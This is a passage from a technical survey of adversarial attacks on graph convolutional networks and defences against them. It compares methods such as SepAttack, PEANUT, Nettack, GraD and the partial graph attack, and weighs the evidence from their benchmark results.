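| In proportion to $q$ | 1.00 |
| Equal change at all five nodes | 0.98 |
| Everything on the hub | 0.62 |
| Everything on one leaf | 0.45 |
| Two leaves changed one way, two the opposite way | 0.25 |

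Equal changes are almost as good as the optimal ones. Direction matters much more, because changes at neighbouring nodes cancel when the GCN adds them up unless they point the same way.

#### How much the degrees contribute

Mafi and colleagues tested the two factors on ordinary GCNs with ReLU, replacing one factor at a time with a random vector. The total squared change was 100 in every case.

| GCN accuracy | Cora | Citeseer | Cora-ML | PubMed |
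|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 82.6% | 74.6% | 85.5% | 86.1% |
| $q$ with random features | 82.6% | 74.6% | 85.4% | 86.0% |
| Random node factor with $w_1$ | 81.1% | 72.2% | 74.3% | 75.0% |
| $q$ with $w_1$ | 65.4% | 62.1% | 28.1% | 42.4% |

They conclude that both factors are necessary. However, the random node factor has positive and negative entries, so the changes at neighbouring nodes partly cancel, as in the last row of the star table. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about degree. They also ran a fairer test, which gives every node an equal change in the direction $w_1$. That attack misled only 3 to 10 percentage points fewer nodes than the optimal allocation at the same budget. Such a small difference is hard to reconcile with their claim that degree is the fundamental graph quantity behind this kind of vulnerability.

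Mafi and colleagues' optimal attack, SepAttack, caused fewer errors than PGD with 40 gradient steps on all four citation networks. On Cora-ML, PGD lowered accuracy by 76.2 points and SepAttack by 57.4. SepAttack is optimal in the theorem's sense, which is that it moves the scores as far as possible in a network without the ReLU, but some of that movement is in nodes that remain correctly classified or were already misclassified.

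SepAttack beat the gradient attacks by an average of 6.5 to 11.9 points on three small heterophilous networks of web pages. But Mafi and colleagues report a largest eigenvalue of about 2.2 to 2.3 for these networks, whereas the normalisation in their proof always gives 1. They may have processed these networks differently, in which case the theorem doesn't cover the graphs they attacked.

Since $q$ depends only on the graph, an attack planned on a GCN should carry over to other architectures that share $w_1$. On Cora-ML and PubMed, where features are continuous numbers, SepAttack reduced accuracy on four other architectures by 97% to 104% as much as on the GCN. PGD transferred about equally well, so transfer did not depend on separating the two factors. On Cora and Citeseer, where features are zeros and ones, SepAttack kept 20% to 73% of its effect and PGD kept 64% to 92%. Mafi and colleagues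 attribute SepAttack's losses to differences in $w_1$ between architectures.

### Reaching a single target

SepAttack maximises the total change in the output rather than the number of flipped predictions, so it makes its largest changes at high-degree nodes, even though low-degree nodes are easier targets. It also edits the features of these influential nodes, whereas Structack adds edges, each of which can flip the prediction for the low-degree node it is attached to.

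When the attacker wants to mislead one target $t$, the optimal allocation changes. Mafi and colleagues show that, among changes made up of one node factor and one feature factor, the best node factor is proportional to $[\hat{A}^L]_{tu}$, the weight with which the features of $u$ reach the target. The best feature direction is the one that most raises the runner-up class relative to the correct class. If the target is a leaf of the star and the network has two layers, the leaf itself gets 61% of the squared budget, the hub gets 24% and each of the other leaves gets 5%. The target leaf gets more than the hub, despite the hub's higher degree, because the leaf's own features have more weight in its prediction.

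An indirect attack has to work through the weights on other nodes' features. If the target has two neighbours that are not linked to each other, and each has a closed neighbourhood of four nodes, the two-layer network without the ReLU gives the target's own features a weight of 0.28 and each neighbour's features a weight of 0.17. Changing a word at a neighbour therefore has about 60% of the effect of changing it at the target. With 12 such neighbours, the weights are 0.24 and 0.05, and a change at a neighbour has only a fifth of the effect of the same change at the target.

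With edges, the attacker connects an outsider $x$ to a neighbour $k$ of the target, and the features of $x$ arrive in two steps with weight

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{N}_k|\sqrt{|\mathcal{N}_t|\,|\mathcal{N}_x|}}$$

Suppose the target has two neighbours, and $k$ and $x$ have closed neighbourhoods of five and three nodes after the new edge is added. The weight is then 0.07, compared with 0.17 if the attacker attaches $x$ directly to the target. The weight is larger when $k$ has fewer edges, and would be 0.11 if $k$ had no neighbour except the target before the attack. The indirect edge also leaves the size of the target's closed neighbourhood unchanged, so it weakens only the evidence that comes through $k$. The lower weight and the unchanged neighbourhood size help explain why Nettack's indirect attack was so much weaker than its direct one.

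The gap is much smaller when the attacker can change only words. Mafi and colleagues attacked 40 correctly classified nodes per dataset, in five runs, with five word changes per target.

| Share of targets misled | Cora, direct | Cora, indirect | Citeseer, direct | Citeseer, indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SepAttack | 23.0% | 19.0% | 19.5% | 15.5% |
| Nettack | 19.5% | 16.5% | 10.5% | 10.0% |

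One likely reason is that a direct attack can change each word only once, so after the most damaging word it can only change less damaging ones, whereas an indirect attack can change the most damaging word at several neighbours.

SepAttack took about 5 milliseconds per target on Cora, while Nettack took about 350. That speed is an advantage. SepAttack also had seven more successes in 200 direct attacks on Cora, but this is weaker evidence for the method. Without the ReLU, the effects of separate word changes add together, so Nettack's greedy search should already find the best set of changes on its surrogate. SepAttack's lead may come from using the attacked model's own weights.

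### PEANUT: injected nodes that relay other nodes' features

*PEANUT* (Kohli and Sikdar, 2026) describes an attack in which the injected nodes need no features of their own. The attacker queries the trained model once for every node's scores, then inserts nodes whose features are all zero. The edges to these nodes can have fractional weights. In a two-layer network, the new nodes collect features from existing nodes in the first layer and send the mixture back out in the second.

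Let $Z$ be the matrix of scores. Each entry of $ZZ^\top$ measures how far the scores of two nodes point the same way. The attack computes the eigenvector of this matrix with the largest eigenvalue, sets its negative entries to zero and scales the rest to use as edge weights. Nodes whose scores fit the most common pattern get the strongest edges, so the injected nodes pass on mostly that pattern. Kohli and Sikdar prove that a closely related choice of edge weights causes the largest possible change in the output of a GCN without the ReLU. This choice uses the features multiplied by the trained weights instead of $Z$, and assumes the attacker can set the normalised edge weights directly.

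They compared the eigenvector with other ways to weight the edges, on a GCN without the ReLU. The table shows the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, when the attacker injects 5% as many nodes as the graph originally had.

| Basis for the edge weights | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top eigenvector of $ZZ^\top$ | 41.6 | 8.9 | 35.5 |
| Random | 33.3 | 6.4 | 29.4 |
| Degree | 10.6 | 1.3 | 20.8 |
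| Betweenness | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Eigenvector centrality | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

Betweenness is how often a node lies on shortest paths between others, and eigenvector centrality is high for nodes whose neighbours are central. Weighting the attack by either measure barely lowers accuracy. A plausible reason is that both concentrate the weight on a few hubs and their surroundings, so most nodes never receive the relayed features. Random weights spread over the whole graph and achieve most of the eigenvector attack's effect. With 1% injected nodes, random weights were slightly more effective than the eigenvector attack on all three datasets, and the eigenvector attack lowered accuracy on Cora by only 0.7 points.

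Much of the attack's power therefore comes from attaching weak edges to a large part of the graph, which many real systems would not permit. In a citation network, for example, a paper either cites another or doesn't. Kohli and Sikdar also describe a version with ordinary edges, but leave improving it to future work.

When the attacker could change the normalised weights directly, two injected nodes cut accuracy on Cora from 86.9% to 27.7%. The F1 score, averaged over the seven classes, fell to 6.2%. Assigning every paper to a single class that contains 27.7% of them would give the same values, so the relayed pattern seems to have outweighed all other information.

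Networks that divide by the total edge weight resist the relay much better. GraphSAGE, which averages over neighbours, lost 3.1 points on Cora with 5% injected nodes, but about 49 when Kohli and Sikdar switched it to sums. This protection disappeared when they gave the injected nodes random positive features instead of zeros, and the averaging version lost 54.5 points.

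## Clustering, communities and links to labelled nodes

Two papers with the same number of neighbours and the same purity can still differ in how those neighbours connect. One paper's neighbours may cite each other, forming triangles, while the other's don't. This tendency of a node's neighbours to link to each other is called clustering, and it is usually high inside communities. Some neighbours may also be among the labelled papers the GCN trained on.

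### How a label reaches an unlabelled paper

Take a two-layer GCN without the ReLU, and suppose the features do nothing except identify each paper. If training starts from zero weights, the score of class $c$ at an unlabelled paper $t$ always has the form

$$\text{score}_c(t)=\sum_{i\in T}[\hat{A}^4]_{ti}\,\alpha_{ic}$$

Here $T$ is the set of labelled papers. The coefficients $\alpha_{ic}$ come from training and are positive when $c$ is the class of paper $i$ and negative otherwise. Each labelled paper therefore raises the score of its own class at $t$ by an amount that depends on the four-step walks between the two papers. The power is four because the GCN mixes features over two steps around $t$ and two steps around $i$.

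Suppose every paper has four neighbours. If the graph has no triangles or longer loops, a labelled neighbour of the target has weight 0.05 and a labelled paper two steps away has half that. If the target and its four neighbours instead form a separate clique, with all five linked to each other, a labelled neighbour has weight 0.20, because many more short walks lead to it. If an attacker deletes the edge between the target and this neighbour, the weight falls to zero in the graph without loops, but only to 0.17 in the clique, where the other three members still connect them.

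However, triangles repeat evidence from the same papers without adding independent evidence. In the clique, only five papers contribute features to the target's two-layer sum, each with weight 0.20. Without triangles, 17 papers contribute and a neighbour's features have weight 0.08, so a single neighbour with unusual words does less harm.

An attacker can also use triangles to give a node's features more weight. Suppose the attacker links a node to the target, and after the attack the target's closed neighbourhood has five nodes and the added node's has three. The added node's features then have weight 0.14. If the attacker has also linked the target to a second node whose closed neighbourhood has three nodes, and the two added nodes are linked to each other, the weight rises to 0.22. This may be why Miller and colleagues observed that Nettack's direct attacks increase the number of triangles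 in the graph.

With real word features, the weight $[\hat{A}^4]_{ti}$ becomes $[\hat{A}^2XX^\top\hat{A}^2]_{ti}$, where $XX^\top$ counts the words that pairs of papers share. A distant labelled paper can then support the target if the papers around it use similar words to those around the target. Nearby labels should therefore matter most when the features reveal little about the class.

### StratDegree and GreedyCover

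Miller and colleagues noticed that nodes with many labelled neighbours were more likely to be classified correctly. This is only a correlation, and such nodes also tend to have more neighbours overall. To test whether labelled neighbours make a GCN harder to attack, they changed which nodes had labels during training.

The first method, StratDegree, labels the 10% of nodes with the highest degree in each class. The second, GreedyCover, tries to give every unlabelled node at least one labelled neighbour, then at least two, and so on. It counts the labelled neighbours of each unlabelled node and keeps a threshold $k$, which starts at zero.

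1. Find the node with the most unlabelled neighbours whose count is exactly $k$, and label it.
2. Add one to the count of each of its unlabelled neighbours.
3. If no node has a neighbour with count $k$, raise $k$ by one.
4. Repeat until 10% of the nodes have labels.

In an example graph of 11 papers, P has neighbours a, b, c, d and e. Q has neighbours a, b, c and d. R has neighbours f, g and h, and one more edge joins e to f.

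| Choice | Paper labelled | Threshold $k$ | Papers whose count rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | 0 | a, b, c, d, e |
| 2 | R | 0 | f, g, h |
| 3 | a (tied with b, c, d) | 0 | Q |
| 4 | Q | 1 | b, c, d |

Q has the second-highest degree, but GreedyCover skips it at first because P already covers all of Q's neighbours. With two labels, GreedyCover picks P and R, and eight of the nine unlabelled papers have a labelled neighbour. Picking by degree alone selects P and Q and leaves four of the nine unlabelled papers without a labelled neighbour, even though the average number of labelled neighbours per unlabelled paper is slightly higher (1.0 instead of 0.89).

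Both methods assume that the defender can choose which nodes to label. StratDegree also needs to know every node's class beforehand, because it takes the same share from each class. If labels are expensive, the defender won't have that information. The first version of GreedyCover avoids this problem by ignoring classes, but a later version also balances the classes.

### Effect on the attacker's budget

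Miller and colleagues trained on 10% of the nodes, used another 10% for validation and tested on the rest. In each of five trials, they attacked 40 targets with Nettack, allowing up to 50 changes per target before training. The table shows the average number of edge changes an indirect attack needed to make the model misclassify a given share of randomly chosen targets.

| Share of targets misled | Random, 10% labelled | Random, 30% labelled | StratDegree | GreedyCover |
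|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer, 20% | 1.5 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Citeseer, 50% | 3.4 | 6.7 | 10.9 | 8.7 |
| Citeseer, 80% | 12.5 | 14.9 | 41.0 | 27.9 |
| Cora, 20% | 2.0 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Cora, 50% | 5.2 | 8.5 | 10.9 | 9.2 |
| Cora, 80% | 13.8 | 21.5 | 29.3 | 17.0 |

Compared with random selection of 10%, the required budget rises by a factor of 2.2 to 3.3 on Citeseer and 1.2 to 2.1 on Cora. Across all their experiments, Miller and colleagues report that the gain is often a factor of 2 and sometimes 4. Some of the averages are imprecise; for example, the StratDegree value of 29.3 on Cora has a standard error of 6.4.

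More labelled neighbours can't fully explain the gain on Citeseer. The average target there had about 0.8 labelled neighbours under either method. Random selection reached the same average with 20% to 25% of the nodes labelled, but the attacker then needed only 15 to 18 changes to mislead 80% of the targets. The comparison is less clear on Cora, where randomly labelling 30% of the nodes beat GreedyCover at two of the three success rates.

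Changing the training set is an intervention, so these experiments show more than a correlation between labels and robustness. But it also changes the targets, because a node in the training set can't be a target. StratDegree removes the hubs from the test set, so the remaining targets have fewer neighbours and many are attached to labelled hubs. An indirect attack through a hub is weak whether or not the hub has a label, because an edge added to a hub has little weight. Some of the gain may therefore come from different targets rather than better training. Attacking the same targets under all three selection methods would separate these two effects.

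#### Cases without a gain

When Nettack changed only words, random selection was often as robust as either method. The gain over random selection was also smaller when Nettack could change both words and edges. Direct attacks on Citeseer succeeded about as easily with either method as with random selection.

Targets with small margins were also often successfully attacked after about the same number of changes, although about 20 changes were needed to lower the margin as much as 10 did under random selection. Targets with large margins had much higher starting margins under random selection, which made them less vulnerable.

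On Polblogs, Nettack rarely misled a target within 50 changes, so Miller and colleagues counted an attack as successful once the correct class was at most 1.5 times as probable as the other class. The attack needed an average of 42 changes to reach this threshold for half of the targets under random selection, and 0.7 under StratDegree. The StratDegree average is so low that it suggests many targets were near or below the threshold before the attack. GreedyCover did better than both, as the attack never reached the threshold for half of the targets within 50 changes.

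The effect on accuracy varied by dataset. Miller and colleagues measured accuracy with the F1 score, which penalises both leaving nodes out of a class and wrongly including them. On Polblogs, the score fell from 0.952 with random selection to 0.939 with StratDegree and 0.911 with GreedyCover. On PubMed, it fell from 0.855 with random selection to 0.843 with StratDegree and 0.852 with GreedyCover. On Citeseer, GreedyCover slightly improved the score.

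#### An attacker who knows the selection rule

Added edges can change which nodes StratDegree or GreedyCover selects for training. Miller and colleagues therefore adapted Nettack for an attacker who knows the selection rule and rejects any change that would alter the training set. With StratDegree, for example, the attacker can't push an unlabelled node's degree above the selection threshold. On Citeseer, this restriction made little difference except at low success rates, and neither method became less robust than random selection.

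This is a weak test of an adaptive attack because it only restricts Nettack's options. An attacker who knows the rule might do better by changing the training set, for example by adding edges to a misleading paper until StratDegree selects it.

### The follow-up study on four networks

In *Complex Network Effects on the Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks*, Miller, Chan and Eliassi-Rad (2023) repeated the comparison with four attacks and eight kinds of classifier. They attacked 25 randomly chosen, correctly classified targets in each of five trials, and balanced GreedyCover's choices by class. The table shows how often Nettack misled a plain GCN.

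| | Random | StratDegree | GreedyCover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer, 10 indirect changes | 68% | 47% | 41% |
| Cora, 10 indirect changes | 57% | 46% | 38% |
| Polblogs, 10 indirect changes | 16% | 10% | 7% |
| PubMed, 10 indirect changes | 46% | 60% | 54% |
| Citeseer, 5 direct changes | 94% | 98% | 91% |
| Cora, 5 direct changes | 93% | 93% | 90% |
| Polblogs, 5 direct changes | 47% | 42% | 50% |
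| PubMed, 5 direct changes | 92% | 95% | 94% |

Each percentage is based on 125 targets, so differences of a few points could easily be due to chance. The gains against indirect attacks on Citeseer and Cora are much larger than that, although they mostly disappear once the attacker can make 50 changes. No dataset shows a clear gain against direct attacks. A direct attacker can add strong evidence for another class to the target itself, and a few labelled neighbours can't outweigh it.

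On PubMed, StratDegree and GreedyCover both made a plain GCN easier to attack. But when the classifier first deleted edges between papers with dissimilar words, each method cut the success rate of attacks that made five direct changes from 78% to 21%. GreedyCover did not consistently reduce accuracy across classifiers, while StratDegree often reduced it somewhat.

Miller and colleagues also tried an adaptive version of PGD that lowers the overall accuracy of a GCN and two defended models. On both Cora and Citeseer, accuracy after the attack was higher when GreedyCover selected the training nodes than when they were selected at random. The attack was adapted to the models, so the experiment did not test whether an attacker could exploit GreedyCover's selection rule.

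### Simulations that vary the graph

The methods help on some of the four real networks but not on others, and the networks differ in too many ways to show why. The follow-up therefore includes simulated graphs with 1,200 nodes, two classes and a mean degree of about 10. These graphs come from four standard random graph models, which combine either similar or very unequal degrees with either low or high clustering.

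To create high homophily, Miller and colleagues split each graph into two halves with few edges between them and gave each half its own class. For lower homophily, they swapped the classes of selected pairs of nodes. They also varied the features: nodes had either only an identifier or 100 binary features that on their own predicted the class with about 50%, 70% or 90% accuracy. They used Nettack's indirect attack in all cases.

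When homophily was high and the features were uninformative, both methods made every type of graph harder to attack. The gain shrank as homophily fell or the features became more informative. The table shows whether the methods still helped with informative features.

| Graph model | Degrees | Clustering | 70% features | 90% features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős–Rényi | Similar | Low | Gain | Gain |
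| Watts–Strogatz | Similar | High | Gain | Gain |
| Barabási–Albert | A few hubs | Low | No gain | No gain, or a loss at low homophily |
| LFR | A few hubs | High | Gain | No gain |

In the journal version of the study, Miller, Chan and Eliassi-Rad (2024) conclude that the gain is largest when homophily and clustering are high, nodes have similar degrees and features are uninformative.

Some of these factors have stronger support than others. The researchers set the features and the homophily while keeping the graph model fixed, so the simulations support a causal effect of both. The effect of features also fits the formula above, in which shared words let distant labels reach the target. The comparison between Erdős–Rényi and Barabási–Albert graphs gives fairly good support for the effect of degree inequality, since both have little clustering and cover the same range of homophily.

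The effect of clustering is harder to isolate. The clustered graphs split more cleanly into two halves, so they could also reach higher homophily, which may explain part of the apparent effect. The simulations also measure how clustering changes the benefit of choosing the training nodes, not whether a node with many triangles around it is harder to mislead.

The result on degrees contradicts the 2020 study, which suggested that the methods benefit from unequal degrees. The study based this on a simulation where all nodes had similar expected degrees, in which the methods helped only at low attack success rates. The later simulations are better evidence because they vary the degree distribution directly.

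On the real networks, the evidence for these explanations is only correlational. A classifier that used only the words reached an F1 score of 0.87 on PubMed, against 0.71 on Cora and 0.75 on Citeseer, which fits the lack of a gain on PubMed. Polblogs has many nodes with hundreds of edges, which might explain why direct attacks there remained effective. With only four networks, many other differences between them could explain these results equally well.

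### Rewiring inside communities

Communities also matter when a large part of the graph changes. The bounds by Kenlay and colleagues weaken as more edges change at a node, even if every new neighbour belongs to the same community as the one it replaces. *On the Stability of Low Pass Graph Filter With a Large Number of Edge Rewires* (Nguyen, He and Wai, 2021) derives a bound that depends on the communities instead.

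A graph filter turns one set of numbers on the nodes into another, much like a GCN layer without trained weights. It rescales the components of those numbers along the eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian, a matrix built from the edges and degrees. Eigenvectors with small eigenvalues have similar values at both ends of most edges. In a graph with $k$ clear communities, the $k$ eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues mostly describe which community each node belongs to. A low-pass filter keeps the components along these eigenvectors and suppresses the rest.

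If $F$ and $F'$ are the filters before and after rewiring, the bound is

$$\|F-F'\|_2\le 2H\eta+L\,\|\Lambda_k-\Lambda'_k\|_2+2H\,\|V_k-V'_k\|_2$$

The matrices $V_k$ and $\Lambda_k$ hold the first $k$ eigenvectors and eigenvalues. $H$ is the largest factor by which the filter multiplies any of these $k$ components, $L$ limits how quickly the filter's factor changes with the eigenvalue, and $\eta$ measures how much of the other components the filter lets through. The bound doesn't include the number of rewired edges. If the communities stay nearly the same and $\eta$ is small, the output changes little.

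Nguyen and colleagues tested this on random graphs with two communities and up to 2,000 nodes. They rewired 10%, 50% or 90% of the edges while preserving the expected number of edges within and between the communities. The change in a low-pass filter's output shrank as the graphs grew. Low-pass filters also remained stable on an email network of 1,005 researchers in 42 departments when edges were rewired only within each department or within each pair of departments.

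High-pass filters based on the unnormalised Laplacian became very unstable, so the low-pass property made a large difference there. With the normalised Laplacian, which is closer to a GCN, both low-pass and high-pass filters stabilised, so the low-pass property may not be necessary in that case.

The theorem limits the change in the whole output but does little to limit the change for a single target. If an attacker moves both edges of a paper with two neighbours to another community, the large-scale communities barely change, but the target loses all its original neighbours. These tests also rewired edges at random, whereas an attacker would choose edges that cross communities, as Structack does by joining distant nodes.

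In graph classification, where the attacker changes the predicted class of a whole graph rather than a single node, the best strategy depends on the model. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Classification via Bayesian Optimisation* (2021) found that attacks on a GCN tended to merge communities or delete edges inside them, whereas attacks on GIN, another graph neural network, tended to strengthen communities.

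### Where attacks place their edges

Labelled nodes can help a GCN resist an attack, but they are also effective targets. *Black-box Gradient Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) reports that when Metattack changed 20% of a graph's edges, it made more changes among the labelled nodes than there were original edges among them.

In *Revisiting Graph Adversarial Attack and Defense from a Data Distribution Perspective*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) counted the edge changes that attacks made on Cora, with 10% of the papers in the training set and a budget of 5% of the edges. 251 of Metattack's 253 changes and 242 of PGD's 245 involved at least one training paper. If an attack chose pairs of papers at random, only about 19% of its changes would involve one.

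They then varied the size of the training set. For each part of the graph, they divided its share of changed edges by its share of original edges, so a score of 1 means the attack did not favour that part. The table shows these scores for Metattack with a budget of 10% of the edges.

| Papers used for training | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between two training papers | 11.88 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
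| Between a training and a test paper | 4.86 | 1.15 | 3.43 |
| Between two test papers | 0.01 | 0.90 | 8.89 |
| Accuracy before the attack | 83.6% | 87.2% | 93.7% |
| Accuracy after the attack | 71.6% | 83.1% | 79.4% |

Metattack concentrates on the smaller of the two sets. PGD kept attacking the training papers even when they made up 90% of the total, and at that share it lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points.

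Li and colleagues explain this as a distribution shift. A GCN learns to recognise classes from the averaged features around the training nodes. If an attack changes these averages but leaves those around the test nodes almost unchanged, the learned rule no longer fits the test nodes. With 10% of the papers used for training and a budget of 10% of the edges, Metattack changed 442 edges between training and test papers, about 1.8 per training paper and about 0.2 per other paper. For graphs with two classes and equal degrees, Li and colleagues prove that the shift from a fixed number of added edges grows as the training set shrinks.

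Li and colleagues also found causal evidence for this explanation by letting features pass in only one direction along Metattack's edges between training and test papers. Compared with ordinary edges, the attack did more damage when only the training papers received features, and much less when only the test papers did. Most of the damage on Cora and Citeseer therefore came from training on altered neighbourhoods. For evasion attacks, Li and colleagues advise against using changes on the training nodes.

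They also note that attacks often avoid high-degree nodes. This suggests another reason StratDegree might help against poisoning, since labelled hubs would give the GCN training examples that are harder to distort. The experiments by Miller and colleagues don't isolate this effect, because StratDegree changes the training nodes, the targets and the number of labelled neighbours at once.

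## How attacks choose targets under a limited budget

An attack that aims to lower accuracy over a whole graph, such as Metattack, has a single budget for all nodes. On Cora, 5% of the edges is about 270 changes for 2,708 papers, so the attacker has to leave most papers alone. Suppose the attacker needs at least 1, 2, 3 and 6 edge changes to make the model misclassify each of four papers. With six changes, the attacker can make it misclassify either the first three papers or only the fourth. Using only five changes on the fourth paper would achieve nothing, and neither would using more changes on a paper that the model already misclassifies.

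The attacker doesn't know these minimum budgets, so most attacks of this kind compute a loss on a surrogate model and change the edge with the largest gradient. The choice of loss therefore largely determines which nodes the attack targets.

### The bias in cross-entropy

The usual loss is cross-entropy, which for one node is $-\log P$, where $P$ is the probability that the surrogate gives to the node's class. (The attacker often lacks the true classes of unlabelled nodes and uses the classes that the surrogate predicts on the original graph.) The attack tries to increase the sum over all nodes. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reasonable Budget Allocation in Untargeted Graph Structure Attacks via Gradient Debias*, show that this favours nodes the attack has already misled. The gradient with respect to the edges is

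$$\nabla_A(-\log P)=-\frac{1}{P}\,\nabla_A P$$

The gradient of $\log P$, where $P$ is the probability the model assigns to a node's correct class, contains the factor $1/P$. This factor is 2.5 when $P=0.4$ and 10 when $P=0.1$, so as the attack lowers a node's $P$, it becomes more likely to use its next edge change on the same node. The GraD attack removes the factor by minimising the sum of $P$ instead of the sum of $\log P$.

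The factor alone overstates the bias, because $P$ barely changes with the scores when $P$ is near zero. If an edge change lowers the score of the node's class by a small amount $\delta$, cross-entropy rises by $(1-P)\delta$ and $P$ falls by $P(1-P)\delta$. The table compares the weights $1-P$ and $P(1-P)$.

| Probability $P$ of the node's class | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight under cross-entropy | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
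| Weight under GraD | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.05 |

In a two-class example from Liu and colleagues, removing one edge lowers $P$ from 0.7 to 0.2 at one node and to 0.6 at its neighbour. The model now misclassifies the first node, so the next change should target the second. Cross-entropy gives the first node twice the weight of the second, whereas GraD gives the second node more weight.

GraD is a poisoning attack that retrains its surrogate after every edge change. The table shows GCN accuracy after changes to 5% of the edges, with the stronger of two Metattack versions for comparison.

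| | Cora | Citeseer | Cora-ML | Polblogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 81.7% | 69.9% | 84.0% | 95.4% |
| Metattack | 75.8% | 60.4% | 76.2% | 75.8% |
| GraD | 71.4% | 55.8% | 75.0% | 69.5% |

The new loss may not explain the whole gain, because the two attacks also compute gradients differently. Metattack computes them through the surrogate's training process, whereas GraD uses ordinary gradients on a trained surrogate. The probabilities after each attack are more direct evidence of the loss's effect. GraD left fewer nodes than Metattack with a very high or very low $P$, as expected if it wasted fewer edges on nodes that were already misclassified. GraD also took slightly less time. It did worse than Metattack in one case, a GraphSAGE model on Polblogs, where accuracy was 66.0% after GraD and 64.1% after Metattack.

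### Losses centred on the class boundary

*Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) had already reported the same problem in evasion attacks on large graphs, where cross-entropy often rose while accuracy stayed the same. A common alternative, the Carlini–Wagner loss, excludes misclassified nodes but counts an equal reduction in margin the same for every correctly classified node. In the worst case, the attacker can use the whole budget on nodes the model classifies confidently without changing a single prediction.

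They conclude that a loss should give no weight to misclassified nodes and favour correctly classified nodes with small margins. They prove that a greedy attack guided by such a loss causes as many nodes as possible to be misclassified, if the attacked nodes don't affect each other and the number of edges needed for each node depends only on its margin. The second assumption is strong, because the number of edges also depends on the node's degree, as the one-layer example showed. Real attacks partly correct for this, because the gradient also reflects degree.

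Restricting cross-entropy to correctly classified nodes meets both conditions when there are two classes. This restriction made a greedy attack more than 200% stronger but hardly helped PGD, which adjusts fractional edges over many steps. Once the model misclassifies a node, the node drops out of the loss, so the edges that caused the error stop gaining weight. When PGD then scales all edges back to fit the budget, the node can return to its correct class.

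Geisler and colleagues therefore propose the loss $\tanh(-m)$, where $m$ is the score for the correct class minus the highest other score. A node's weight is 1 at the boundary, 0.42 at $m=\pm1$ and 0.01 at $m=\pm3$, so PGD keeps pushing a misclassified node until it is safely past the boundary. With two classes, GraD's loss has the same shape, because $P=\tfrac12\left(1+\tanh(m/2)\right)$.

### Five statistics as predictors of a successful attack

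A loss favours some nodes over others, but the attack still considers all of them. The partial graph attack (PGA), which Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Efficient Partial Graph Adversarial Attack*, introduce, picks a set of vulnerable nodes first and spends the whole budget on them. (This is a different group from the one that proved the theorem on homophily.)

To see how much nodes differ in how easily they can be attacked, researchers attacked each one separately with SGA, a gradient attack that links the target only to nodes in the class the model ranks second for it. Most nodes were misclassified after a few added edges. The researchers call a node vulnerable if one added edge is enough, and they measure how much of a whole-graph attack's budget goes to edges attached to vulnerable nodes. Existing attacks could have spent more of their budget on these edges.

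An attacker wants to recognise vulnerable nodes without attacking each one. Zhu and colleagues therefore compared five statistics: degree, PageRank, eigenvector centrality, clustering coefficient (the share of pairs of a node's neighbours that are linked) and classification margin. They ran PGD against a GCN and divided the nodes it had classified correctly into those it misclassified after the attack and those it still classified correctly. They used three measures of how well each statistic separates the two groups.

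- A decision tree splits the nodes by one statistic at a time, and a statistic scores highly if its splits separate the groups well.
- Analysis of variance compares the difference between the group averages with the spread inside each group.
- Mutual information measures how much knowing the statistic reduces uncertainty about the group, even if the relationship is not a straight line.

Degree and margin scored highest in most cases. Zhu and colleagues also trained a classifier on each pair of statistics for 66% of the nodes and tested it on the rest. The degree and margin pair again did best in most cases.

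The result agrees with the arithmetic of earlier sections, but the way the nodes were grouped weakens it. PGD has one budget for the whole graph, so some nodes may have stayed correctly classified only because PGD used none of it on them. A statistic can then score highly just by predicting which nodes PGD attacks. The edge counts from the separate SGA attacks would be better labels. PageRank's low ranking also doesn't show that it is uninformative, because PageRank is closely related to degree, and a decision tree that has already split by degree gains little from it. The comparison leaves out purity and links to labelled nodes, though both can affect the margin.

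### How the partial graph attack selects its targets

PGA selects targets with three filters. It has no access to the true classes, so it measures a node's margin as the gap between the node's two highest class scores.

1. Drop nodes with a very small margin, since the model has probably misclassified them already.
2. Of the rest, keep only nodes with a low degree.
3. Also require that the margin is not large.

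The targets therefore have few neighbours and a small but not tiny margin. The cut-offs for degree and margin are set as a share of the nodes. Zhu and colleagues varied this share between 0.45 and 0.85, and attack strength changed little.

PGA then limits the edges it considers. For additions, it considers only new neighbours from the runner-up class of one of the targets, and uses a single gradient calculation on a surrogate to select the most promising. For removals, it considers only nodes within a few steps of a target. It repeatedly computes gradients for the remaining candidates and changes several edges at once, using a loss that combines $\tanh(-m)$ with the restricted cross-entropy.

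The next table shows GCN accuracy after evasion attacks that changed 5% of the edges. GreedyRBCD, an attack by Geisler and colleagues, saves memory by considering only a random sample of possible edges at a time.

| | Cora | Citeseer | Cora-ML | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 82.0% | 71.5% | 82.9% | 79.2% |
| PGD with $\tanh(-m)$ | 72.3% | 65.6% | 71.7% | 68.9% |
| GreedyRBCD | 68.9% | 62.9% | 67.2% | 29.6% |
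| PGA, random targets | 70.0% | 63.4% | 67.4% | 44.6% |
| PGA, margin filter without degree | 67.6% | 63.4% | 63.9% | 33.0% |
| PGA, degree filter without margin | 68.3% | 61.6% | 63.8% | 30.7% |
| PGA | 66.3% | 61.1% | 62.6% | 30.0% |

PGA lowers accuracy by 1.7 to 4.6 points more than GreedyRBCD on the first three datasets. With random targets, it does slightly worse than GreedyRBCD, so its advantage comes from how it chooses targets. On Citeseer, selecting targets by margin without using degree works no better than random selection. When Zhu and colleagues deliberately attacked robust nodes on Cora, accuracy fell only to 75.5%.

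On PubMed, PGA did slightly worse than GreedyRBCD, perhaps because the budget was large for the number of targets. It allowed about 2,200 edge changes for the 692 targets PGA had selected, and a separate attack succeeded on 511 of those targets by adding just one edge for each. On Cora, the budget allowed only about 264 changes for 276 targets.

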